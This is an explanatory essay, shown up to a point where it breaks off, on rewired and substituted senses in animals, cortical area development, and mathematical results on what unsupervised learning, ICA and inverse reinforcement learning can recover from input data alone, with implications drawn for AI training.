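# Rewired and substituted senses and what input statistics alone can determine

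## What it means for input to determine what is learned

Sensory rewiring redirects nerve fibres from one sense organ into a part of the brain that normally serves another sense. Neuroscientists have done this surgically in newborn hamsters, mice and ferrets. Sensory substitution is a gentler method that uses a device to turn signals meant for one sense into signals for another, so that a blind person can, for instance, hear a camera image as sound. Both bear on the old question of how much of what a brain ends up doing comes from the signals that reach it and how much from the way it grew. In ferrets whose eyes feed the auditory pathway, the auditory cortex comes to respond to visual patterns. Some writers infer that cortex is a general-purpose learner whose input determines what it becomes, and that training data likewise determine what an AI model becomes.

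The relevant property of the input is its statistics, meaning the regularities in the signals a learner receives, such as which values occur and which occur together. For example, neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be about equally bright. How much these regularities can determine on their own depends on how the signals reach the learner and on what the learner is like before receiving them.

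### From eye and ear to cortex

The neocortex (from here on, the cortex) is the layered sheet of nerve cells that forms the outer surface of the mammalian brain. Visual signals reach it by a fairly short route, described in *Neuroanatomy, Visual Pathway*, an entry in the online medical reference StatPearls. Fibres from the retina, at the back of each eye, leave in the optic nerve. The two nerves meet at the optic chiasm, where fibres from the nasal half of each retina cross to the other side of the brain. Most of the optic fibres then end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a cluster of cells in the thalamus, which lies in the middle of the brain and relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. A second set of fibres runs from this nucleus to the primary visual cortex, V1. A minority of the optic fibres go to the midbrain instead, some of them to the superior colliculus.

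Auditory signals pass through more stations. StatPearls' *Neuroanatomy, Auditory Pathway* lists the cochlear nuclei, the superior olivary nuclei, the lateral lemniscus and the inferior colliculus before the medial geniculate nucleus (the thalamic station for hearing) and the auditory cortex. The first cortical area on this route, the primary auditory cortex (A1), therefore works on signals that several earlier stations have already transformed.

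*Fate and freedom in developing neocortical circuits* (Jabaudon, 2017) describes how both routes deliver their signals mainly to layer 4 of the cortex's six layers. Cells there pass the signals to the layers above and below. The layers above connect to further areas, such as the secondary visual cortex (V2). The layers below send the signals back down to other parts of the thalamus, and from there they travel up to the secondary areas.

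An area like V1 is less of a natural object than its name suggests. *Retinotopic organization of extrastriate cortex in the owl monkey* describes a visual area as "a human label" for a patch of normally developed adult cortex, and gives five kinds of evidence that researchers use to draw its borders: the map it contains, the appearance and arrangement of its cells, its connections, how its cells respond, and the effects of damaging it. These criteria mostly agree in V1 but may disagree in a rewired brain, so the answer to "has A1 become visual cortex?" can be yes by one criterion and no by another.

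A map here is an orderly layout in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring receptors. V1 has a two-dimensional map of the retina, and therefore of visual space. A1 has a map of sound frequency, from low to high. Pallas (2017) points out in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* that this map has only one dimension, which matters a good deal when a two-dimensional image is mapped onto it. In many mammals V1 also has an orientation map, in which cells that prefer edges of the same tilt are grouped in patches.

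### Protomap and protocortex

How do the areas get where they are? Two proposals from the late 1980s set the terms of the debate.

Cortical neurons form deep in the embryonic brain, in the lining of a fluid-filled ventricle. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Determinants of Neocortical Parcellation* (Rakic, 1988) treats this lining as a mosaic of small units. Each unit sends out about a hundred neurons, one after another, along the same guide fibre, and they form a column in the cortex with the latest arrivals on top. The columns keep the same arrangement as the units they came from, so any pattern on the ventricle's lining carries over to the cortical surface. Rakic suggested that regulatory genes lay down such a pattern, a "proto map" of the future cortical areas, before any sensory input arrives.

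O'Leary, in *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?*, argued a year later that the young cortex is much more uniform than this implies, and that many differences between areas appear only after the neurons are in place, influenced by the fibres that reach them. In newborn rats, for instance, layer 5 cells throughout the cortex, including V1 and A1, send fibres towards the spinal cord. In adults, only cells in the sensory and motor areas for the body still have these fibres, because the others have been pruned. Mice bred to have extra whiskers also grow an extra cluster of cells in the touch cortex for each extra whisker that has enough nerve fibres.

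One experiment has been used to support both sides of the argument. Rakic removed both eyes from monkey fetuses at around day 60 of a 165-day pregnancy, before fibres from the lateral geniculate nucleus had grown into the cortex. The nucleus ended up with fewer than half its normal number of cells, and V1 with less than half its normal surface. But the V1 that formed had the usual thickness and layers and a sharp border with V2, all without any signal from a retina. Rakic took that as evidence of markers within the cortex itself. O'Leary focused on the tissue that should have become V1 but had apparently taken on the cell arrangement and outgoing connections of V2, which suggests that the number of incoming fibres determines how much V1 there is. Both readings fit the data, and Rakic's own preferred hypothesis was that this tissue was a hybrid, with the genes of V1 and the connections of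 V2.

Neither Rakic nor O'Leary held the extreme view that the labels now suggest. In Rakic's model, input could shrink an area after genes had allotted its columns. O'Leary granted that experiments that disturb development can show only that areas are "not irreversibly predetermined", not that they lack a predetermined fate. This caveat also applies to every later rewiring study.

More recent work has mostly merged the two. *Development and Arealization of the Cerebral Cortex* (2019) combines them in a single model, and *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* reports strong evidence for a partial protomap at the front and back ends of the human cortex, already visible in cells that are still dividing. In *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025) measured gene activity in more than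 18 million cells, most of them from fetal human cortex. Most areas shaded gradually into one another from front to back, as a protomap of chemical gradients would predict. The exception was V1, which had a sharp border with V2 by week 20 of pregnancy but not at week 18, and only in neurons that had finished migrating. Fibres from the thalamus reach the cortex as early as weeks 12 to 14, and Qian and colleagues, who include Rakic, suspect that these fibres help to form the border. They infer this from the timing and from animal studies. Jabaudon, for example, reports that when V1 loses its normal thalamic input it takes on molecular features of V2, as though V2 were the default.

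A fetus at week 20 has seen nothing, though, so if thalamic fibres do set that border, they do it by contact, chemical signals or firing that light did not cause. An influence from outside the cortex need not carry any information about the world. O'Leary's side of the dispute can therefore be right about an area even if input statistics, meaning regularities in what the animal sees or hears, played no part.

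### Instructive and permissive input

Developmental biologists call input instructive if its pattern shapes what forms, and permissive if development needs some activity but no particular pattern of it.

Input can supply the information that is learned or only enable the learning, and an example in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* shows why the two are hard to tell apart experimentally. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous firing sweep across its retina while the retina's fibres form a map in the superior colliculus, in which neighbouring retinal cells connect to neighbouring targets. For the waves to instruct that map, their pattern has to contain information about how far apart two retinal cells are, and it does, because nearby cells fire more synchronously than distant ones. But the waves also cause periodic rises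 in a signalling molecule that growing fibres need in order to react to ephrins, chemical markers whose concentration changes steadily across the target. If this is their role, the ephrins specify the layout and the waves only allow the fibres to respond to it.

Silencing the retina could disrupt the map whether the pattern of activity shapes it or the map only needs some activity to form, so silencing can't distinguish the two. An experimenter has to change the pattern while keeping the total amount of activity the same. Jabaudon cites work that did this by controlling neurons with light and found that the relative timing of activity in the two eyes guides the separation of their fibres.

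Whether input determines what is learned can also change within days. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An early phase of instructive plasticity*, showed several hours of unusual moving patterns to ferrets with no previous visual experience. In the least mature animals, cells in the visual cortex came to prefer those patterns. In animals one to ten days more mature, the same patterns produced the ordinary preference for one direction of motion. The role of input can also differ between the coarse and fine parts of one map. Kaas (1988), in *Development of Cortical Sensory Maps*, concluded that crude maps form without instructions from the sense organ, but that the sense organ has an important role in the detail. Similarly, *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that patchy activity develops in ferret V1 without vision, but the patches come to respond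 reliably to edges of particular tilts only with visual experience.

### What else goes into the result

It helps to write the outcome of learning as a function with all its arguments showing:

W = F(X, R, A, W₀, U, S)

W is the learned state, meaning the connection strengths in a brain or the weights of an artificial network. The other letters stand for the factors that produce it.

| Term | In a developing cortex | In an AI system |
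|---|---|---|
| X, the input | signals arriving through the thalamus, spontaneous firing included | text, images or other examples, without labels or rewards |
| R, the objective or reward | mostly unknown; reward signals come from elsewhere in the brain | the error measure with any labels it uses, or the reward |
| A, the architecture | cell types, layers and the main connections | the network's layout and size |
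| W₀, the initialisation | connection strengths when learning starts, including maps present at birth | weights before training begins |
| U, the learning rule | for example, strengthening connections between cells that fire together | usually gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces error |
| S, the order of presentation | what the animal meets at which age | the sequence of examples and training stages |

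These terms are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In a language model that learns to predict the next word, the same text supplies both the input (X) and the correct answer (part of R). In a brain, there is no clear boundary between A and W₀, and U changes over time. Pallas notes that the threshold for changing a connection rises with age. This is one reason for critical periods, the stages of development when input has effects that the same input would not have later. Experiments also tend to change several terms at once. Removing a fetal monkey's eyes takes away activity (X), but it also halves the number of cells in the thalamic relay (A).

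Factors other than the input can affect what is learned even when the data look sufficient. Suppose a learner sees pairs of numbers in which the second always equals the first, and has to output that number as a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any weights that add up to 1 do this perfectly. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), because each step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (1, 0), the weights never change, because the error is already zero. The two learners have the same inputs, objective, architecture and learning rule, and they give the same output for any pair of equal numbers. But for the pair (2, 6), the first outputs 4 and the second outputs 2.

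An experimenter can show that input changes what is learned by varying the input while holding everything else fixed. To show that input determines what is learned, they would have to hold the input fixed, vary everything else, and find that what is learned stays the same. The famous rewiring experiments are of the first kind, because a rewired ferret still has a ferret's cortex, with its six layers, its cell types and its rules for strengthening connections.

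### Location, computation and goals

Arguments from rewired brains also tend to conflate where in the brain a function is located, what that tissue computes, and which outcomes the whole learner acts to bring about. Evidence about one of these can be nearly worthless for understanding another.

The protomap dispute is largely about location. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) shows how a region's location and its computation can have different origins. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed patches of cortex that responded specifically to those symbols, and the patches formed in consistent places from one monkey to the next. People who can read likewise have a region for text in a consistent place, which people who cannot read lack. Neither monkeys nor humans evolved a region for printed characters, so experience must determine what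 these patches respond to. Arcaro and Livingstone attribute the consistent placing to maps already present at birth, which limit where a specialisation can develop. Asking whether such a region is innate or learned is therefore confusing unless its position and what it responds to are considered separately.

Input statistics alone do not determine a system's goals. Two programs could be trained on the same set of chess positions, one to win and the other to lose. Both would have to track which pieces attack which, and their internal encodings of the board could well be similar. But the program trained to lose would give away its queen, because it was rewarded differently. Similarly, finding cells tuned to the tilt of an edge in a ferret's auditory cortex is evidence about computation, but not about whether the ferret will approach food or run from it.

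### Three claims about AI that sound alike

When people say that an AI model is its data, they may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that inputs alone determine the result, whatever the objective, architecture, starting weights, learning rule and order of the inputs. James Betker came close to this when he wrote, as an engineer at OpenAI, that a model's dataset determines its behaviour and nothing else does. Taken literally, the claim is false, because the two chess programs are a counterexample. Hardly anyone would defend this version, though it is the one people repeat.

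A more careful claim is that inputs and objective together determine what is learned. This accounts for the chess programs, since their objectives differ. It does not account for the two learners that answered 4 and 2, so it cannot hold for all data. It might hold for data rich enough to rule out every solution but one. Whether such data exist, and for which kinds of learner, is partly a mathematical question.

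The most modest claim is that data explain most of the differences among AI systems as people currently build them. This claim is about variation across a population. If every wheat field gets the same water, water explains none of the variation in yield, even though the wheat would die without it. Similarly, ten language models that share a basic design, an objective and a training method might differ almost entirely because of their data. Knowing this would help someone choose among the ten, but it wouldn't help predict what happens when a developer changes the objective.

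## What can be recovered from input alone in theory

Researchers have studied this question mainly in unsupervised learning, where a learner receives inputs without labels or rewards. The best-known success is a 1990s program that was trained on photographs and learned filters much like the cells of V1. There are also theorems about when a learner can recover what produced its inputs, and several are discouraging.

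### Edge filters from photographs

A cell's receptive field is the region of the input that affects its firing, and the pattern there that excites it. Simple cells in V1 have receptive fields that cover a small part of the scene, and they respond best to edges of a particular tilt and detail of a particular fineness. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether all three properties could follow from the statistics of natural scenes.

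They treated each small image as a weighted sum of basic patterns:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

I(x, y) is the brightness at one point. Each φᵢ is a pattern that stays the same for all images, and aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in this particular image. Many sets of patterns could reproduce the images equally well, so Olshausen and Field added a preference for sparse codes, in which most of the amounts are close to zero. The program minimises this cost:

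E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures how badly the code reproduces the image. The second is the penalty for using many patterns at once, λ sets how much that penalty matters, and σ is a scaling constant. One penalty they tried was S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, a code with amounts (1, 0) of two patterns has a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. A code with amounts (0.71, 0.71) has the same total power, but its penalty is about 0.81.

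Learning alternates between two steps. The program first holds the patterns fixed and finds the amounts that minimise E for each image. After every hundred images, it shifts the patterns slightly in the direction that reduces the average cost. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and used 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches the patterns had settled, and the vast majority were small, tilted edges or bars at various scales. They were stubbier than the receptive fields of real simple cells, with an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3 instead of about 2.

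The edges came from the photographs, since nothing in the program specified edges. When Olshausen and Field built artificial images out of single bright pixels, the program recovered single pixels, and when they built them out of gratings that filled the whole patch, it recovered gratings.

But they depended on the technique as well as the photographs. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that also works without labels, looks for uncorrelated patterns that account for as much of the variance as possible. On natural photographs it produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of them unlike any known cell in the cortex. It uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it gives practically the same patterns when the waves that make up the photographs are randomly shifted, which removes the edges but keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail. In the notation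 of the previous section, the same X with a different R gave a different W.

Objectives other than sparseness also work. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) points out that models based on sparse codes, on efficient transmission of information and on rules for changing synapses all arrive at similar filters, and attributes this to their shared use of nonlinear Hebbian learning. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. In the nonlinear version, the change depends on a nonlinear function of the receiving cell's activity, which makes it sensitive to more than pairwise correlations. Many learning methods can therefore develop edge filters from natural images, though principal component analysis is not one of them. Olshausen and Field left some properties of V1 unexplained, such as the preference of many simple cells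 for one direction of motion.

### Hearing, touch and altered rearing

A learning method that produces V1-like filters from images might also produce A1-like filters from sound. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand and colleagues tested five unsupervised algorithms, including sparse coding, on data for three senses. They used photographs for vision and a mixture of speech and natural sounds for hearing. No suitable data existed for touch, so they had volunteers in blue latex gloves pick up objects dusted with white powder, 1,248 times in all. The powder on each glove showed where the hand had touched the object.

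All five algorithms gave broadly the right results in all three senses. The touch filters, for example, mostly stayed within a single finger and were larger on the palm, like the receptive fields of cells in the touch cortex of monkeys. But none of the five produced the round "blob" receptive fields that some V1 cells have, and their sound filters all responded best to slow changes in loudness, whereas A1 cells respond best to changes at an intermediate rate.

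A match with normal adult cells can't show when the adaptation happened. Evolution could have built the statistics of natural scenes into the genome, with the animal's own experience adding little. Saxe and colleagues therefore altered the inputs to imitate experiments that had changed what animals saw, heard or felt. They removed all but one orientation from most of the images, as goggles had done for kittens. They also added a pulsing tone to the sounds, as in an experiment on rats, and fused two fingers of the glove, as surgeons had done with the fingers of adult owl monkeys. The filters changed in the same direction as the animals' cells. More filters than normal were tuned to the goggles' orientation and to the tone, and some touch filters spanned both joined fingers.

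Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and reported the settings that fitted best, which makes a good fit less surprising. They also chose the settings using one sense and tested them on the other two. The fits were slightly worse but showed the same pattern. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) used three sparse models to simulate six kinds of abnormal rearing in cats, including a covered eye and a squint. All three models reproduced the main changes in every condition.

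This is good evidence that one kind of learning rule could serve several senses, and Saxe and colleagues note that it would fit the edge-preferring cells found in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets. It is weaker evidence that input shapes receptive fields in a normal animal. Hunt and colleagues point out that receptive fields have considerable structure before the eyes open, and also in animals reared in the dark. They also limit their claim to the outcome of development, not its course. Since all five algorithms tested by Saxe and colleagues favor sparse codes, their agreement shows that the other details of such an algorithm matter little, but not what a learner that didn't favor sparse codes would do.

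### When data cannot separate two explanations

Olshausen and Field's program recovered the hidden components of their artificial images. A learner can count on doing this only if the components are identifiable. A hidden quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, only one answer would fit unlimited data.

The standard setting for studying this is independent component analysis (ICA). Some hidden sources vary independently, and the learner observes only mixtures of them, like two microphones that each pick up two people talking. In the linear case, x = As, where s lists the sources, x lists the observations, and the matrix A holds the mixing weights. The learner has to work out A and s from x.

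Suppose there are two sources, s₁ and s₂, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the mixing matrix be

A = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]

so that x₁ = 2s₁ and x₂ = s₂. Each microphone hears one speaker. Now replace A with AR, where R is a rotation by 45 degrees. The observations become

x₁ = √2 (s₁ − s₂) and x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

and each microphone hears both speakers. The covariance matrix, which lists the variances of the observations and how they vary together, is AAᵀ in the first case. In the second it is (AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ, and since a rotation multiplied by its transpose gives the identity matrix, this is AAᵀ again. Both equal diag(4, 1), meaning that x₁ has variance 4, x₂ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

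For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the covariance matrix fixes the entire distribution. The two arrangements therefore produce the same observations with the same probabilities, and no amount of recording could tell them apart. The same is true for any other angle of rotation.

Now let each source be a coin flip, equal to +1 or −1. With A, the observations fall on the four corners of a rectangle, (±2, ±1). With AR, they fall on the corners of a diamond, at (±2.83, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The covariance matrix is still diag(4, 1) in both cases, but a handful of observations is enough to tell them apart. In the diamond, x₂ is zero whenever x₁ is not, so the two observations are uncorrelated but not independent. A learner that looks for independence can use this to undo the rotation, which is impossible for a learner that uses only correlations, such as principal component analysis.

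*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) reviews the general result that linear ICA is identifiable up to the order and scale of the sources if at most one of them is Gaussian. The remaining ambiguity is harmless. In a recording of several speakers, the numbering of the speakers is arbitrary, and making a source twice as loud while halving its mixing weight gives the same sound. Sparse sources are strongly non-Gaussian, which helps to explain why a preference for sparseness works on photographs.

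### Nonlinear mixtures

The causes of real sensory input rarely just add together. An object's position, shape and lighting combine nonlinearly to form an image, so the realistic model is x = f(s), where f is an unknown function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that the independence of the sources is then no longer enough to recover them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) describes the core of their argument. For any two random variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. A learner could therefore take x₁ itself as one of the hidden sources and g as the other.

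Height and weight illustrate the construction. They are strongly related, since tall people tend to be heavier. But suppose we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. These percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. The data therefore fit a world with two independent causes, height and weight-for-height, but they fit equally well a world whose causes are weight and height-for-weight, or infinitely many others. As *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) notes, these solutions have no simple relation to one another, so the ambiguity is far worse than not knowing the order and scale of the causes.

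Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when trying to build disentangled representations, in which each number in a network's internal code tracks one factor of the scene, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee this for arbitrary data. Any set of two or more independent factors z with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors f(z) that have exactly the same distribution, although every new factor depends on every old one. If z were size and brightness, both Gaussian, the new factors could be size plus brightness and size minus brightness, suitably scaled. A world built from the new factors can produce exactly the same images. Any code that is disentangled for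 one world is entangled for the other, and no method can tell from the images alone which world produced them.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple images. They used six objectives, six settings for how strongly each objective encouraged disentangling, and 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights. All the networks had the same architecture and optimiser. The researchers knew the true factors, so they could score how well each network had separated them.

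On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores within a data set. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%, so networks with the same images, objective, architecture and learning rule often differed greatly in how well they recovered the factors. The researchers found no dependable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings that did well on one data set matched or beat a random choice on another only 59% of the time.

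The toy images and small networks limit how far these percentages apply to other systems. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the same group stresses that the theorem covers arbitrary data, whereas real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Much of the later work is about what extra knowledge makes nonlinear ICA identifiable again, and the most natural candidate is time. The height-and-weight construction treats each observation as a separate draw, but eyes and ears receive continuous streams. If each hidden source depends on its own past and the sources are independent of each other across time, false sources can usually be detected, because they are independent at any one moment but one still helps to predict the other's next value. *Identifiability of latent-variable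 and structural-equation models* (2023) reports a proof by Hyvärinen and Morioka that sources with strong enough and sufficiently non-Gaussian dependence over time are identifiable, except for their order, their sign and any stretching of their scales that keeps larger values larger. Sources can also become identifiable if their statistics, such as their variance, change from one period to the next.

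A more general approach uses an auxiliary variable, which the learner observes alongside the input. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives the time segment, a class label and the experimental condition as examples. The sources are identifiable if their distributions differ enough across values of this variable. The time segment comes with the input, but somebody has to supply a class label, so a result that uses one no longer concerns input alone.

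Another approach is to restrict the mixing itself. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) assumes that the mixing is sparse, so that each source influences only some of the observations, in a suitable pattern. This assumption makes the sources identifiable without any auxiliary variable.

These results are more encouraging for brains than the 1999 theorem might suggest, since an animal's input has plenty of structure in time. But each result depends on assumptions about the world and the learner. If the world has independent sources with rich enough histories, a learner that looks for such sources will find them given unlimited data. A learner that treats the frames of a film as unrelated pictures gains nothing from their order. And if size and colour are correlated in the world, as they are in ripening fruit, a learner that insists on independent factors will look for independence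 that doesn't exist.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is a similar problem, with behaviour replacing the observations and a reward function replacing the hidden sources. It matters for any learner whose input consists of what others do, such as an AI system trained on demonstrations. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes an action, moves to state s′ and receives a reward. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

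Designers of such systems sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning, which they call shaping. This can go wrong. If an agent earns a bonus for every step towards a goal and pays nothing for steps away from it, it can do well by going round in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, known as its potential, and add

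F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it.

For example, suppose a robot at A can go straight to a goal G or take a detour through B. Arriving at G earns 10, and γ is 0.9. The direct route is worth 10, and the detour, which arrives one step later, is worth 9. Now set Φ(A) = 5, Φ(B) = 20 and Φ(G) = 0. This adds 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 to the reward for moving from A to B, and subtracts 20 from the reward for moving from B to G and 5 from the reward for moving from A to G. The direct route is now worth 5 and the detour is worth 13 − 0.9 × 10 = 4, so the direct route is still better by exactly 1, even though the new rewards seem to describe an agent that loves B and dislikes finishing. On any route, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ after discounting, leaving only −Φ(A), which is the same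 for every route from A.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, without further knowledge of the environment, the only other change to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying it by a positive number.

Different rewards can even produce the same learning at every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. One agent receives the shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical updates, and under nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, they also behave identically. A difference in R can therefore have the same effect as a difference in W₀.

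Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, therefore faces an ambiguity that more observation won't remove. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, considers an agent that is more likely to take better actions and usually, but not always, takes the best one. Kang explains that even an observer who knows γ and how the environment responds to each action can identify this agent's reward only up to a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general environments and adds that rewards for situations the agent never encounters can take any value.

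An agent that makes some mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a perfect agent's behaviour fits a wider class of rewards. It reveals only which actions are best, whereas the frequency of an imperfect agent's errors also reveals how much better they are.

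Economists who study human choices resolve the ambiguity by assuming part of the reward in advance rather than inferring all of it from the data. In a classic model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification. Kang shows that if the reward for one action is known in every state, the data are enough to determine the rest.

None of this matters much for reproducing the behaviour in the same environment, but it can matter a lot when the environment changes. Suppose the robot is rewarded for its actions, regardless of where they lead. At A, the original reward gives 0 for "left" (towards B) and 10 for "right" (to G), and the shaped reward gives 13 and 5. Both make the robot go right. If the corridor is rebuilt so that "left" ends the run immediately, the robot with the original reward still goes right, but the one with the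 shaped reward goes left for the 13. Watching agents in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments differ enough in the effects of actions, what an observer learns will transfer to new environments, even though the reward is still not fully identified.

### Preferences and irrationality

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its reward, but nobody knows this about people. For example, a man who keeps buying lottery tickets may enjoy the thrill or misjudge the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where both the reward and the degree of rationality are unknown.

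Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and must infer p and R from it. To separate this problem from an ordinary lack of data, they assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Even so, any reward function fits any policy π, because the planner could be one that outputs π regardless of the reward. So whatever an observer does to try to help the person, some reward function that fits the evidence makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

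Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that absurd explanations that fit the data can't be dismissed here as needlessly complicated, the way scientists usually dismiss them. They measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by this measure several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to follow π. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Describing either takes little more than describing π itself.

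If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so does the reward −R paired with a planner that does the opposite of what p would do. For example, when the chess program that was trained to lose gives away its queen, we can explain this by saying that its goal is to lose and it plays well towards that goal, or that its goal is to win and it plays as badly as possible. The second description is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first, so simplicity gives no real reason to choose between them.

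Parts of the argument are less certain than the one-line proof. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that flipping a sign or looking up an action takes little code in any reasonable language. Their argument also requires the sensible explanation to be complicated, which they support with informal arguments and leave as a conjecture. For instance, a full account of a human planner would have to specify why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine.

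People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. A machine would need some of them too, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few, it could learn the rest from data.

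### Biases that pick an answer

All these theorems are about how many answers fit the data, not which one a particular learner will reach. A learner can reach the same answer every time even though infinitely many others fit. In the previous section's example, any two weights that add up to 1 solved the problem, but gradient descent from (0, 0) always ends at (½, ½). If every learner started there, they would all agree, and an observer might conclude that the data had determined the answer.

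An inductive bias of this kind can even outweigh the data for a while. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a result from singular learning theory, which studies how complexity affects learning in models such as neural networks. For a learner that follows the rules of Bayesian probability and has seen n examples, each solution has a score of roughly

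n × (error per example) + (complexity) × log n

and the lowest score wins. Suppose a simple solution makes an error that is larger by 0.001 per example but has a complexity that is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, its extra error costs it 1 point and its simplicity saves it 69. The accurate solution overtakes it only at about 117,000 examples. Networks in practice learn by gradient descent, which need not follow the Bayesian rule, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that the theory has been a useful guide to how structure develops in them. Their concern is that the simple solution may not be the one the designers intended.

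A bias can consistently lead a learner to the same wrong solution. Locatello and colleagues give two requirements for avoiding this. The learner needs a bias that favours some solutions over others, and the data must be of a kind for which those solutions are the true ones. Sparse coding on photographs seems to meet both, since it starts from random patterns and arrives at edges, which are common in natural scenes. The disentangling networks didn't meet even the first, since their scores differed so much across 50 seeds. Experiments can test how firmly a given architecture and learning rule favour one answer, by training many networks on the same data or raising many animals on the same input and measuring how far they agree.

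## Ferrets whose eyes were connected to the auditory pathway

Saxe and colleagues tested algorithms that each used the same learning rule to learn edge filters from photographs and sound filters from recordings. Testing whether real cortex is as flexible requires sending visual signals to cortex that normally handles sound, early enough in life to affect how it develops. Mriganka Sur and colleagues first did this in ferrets in 1988. Much of the discussion of cortex as a general-purpose learner, in both neuroscience and AI, goes back to their experiments.

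### Making room for retinal fibres

The method comes from work on hamsters that Gerald Schneider began in the 1970s. Retinal fibres normally end in large numbers in the superior colliculus. If a surgeon destroys its upper layers in a newborn hamster, surviving fibres grow into parts of the thalamus that normally receive few or none. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, retinal synapses in one secondary visual relay, the lateral posterior nucleus, increase fourfold. Frost then added a second lesion, which deprived another part of the thalamus of its usual input. When he cut the tract that carries touch signals to the thalamus, retinal fibres grew into the thalamic relay for touch, and when he cut the auditory tract instead, they grew into the medial geniculate nucleus, the relay for hearing.

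Sur moved the experiment to ferrets because their visual system is well developed and much like a cat's. They are also born very immature, after about 41 days of pregnancy compared with 63 in cats, as Angelucci (1996) explains in *Experimental Retinal Projections to The Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, a thesis from Sur's laboratory. A surgeon can therefore operate on a one-day-old ferret at a stage that a cat reaches in the womb. At that age the fibres from the thalamus have reached only the subplate, a layer just beneath the cortex proper.

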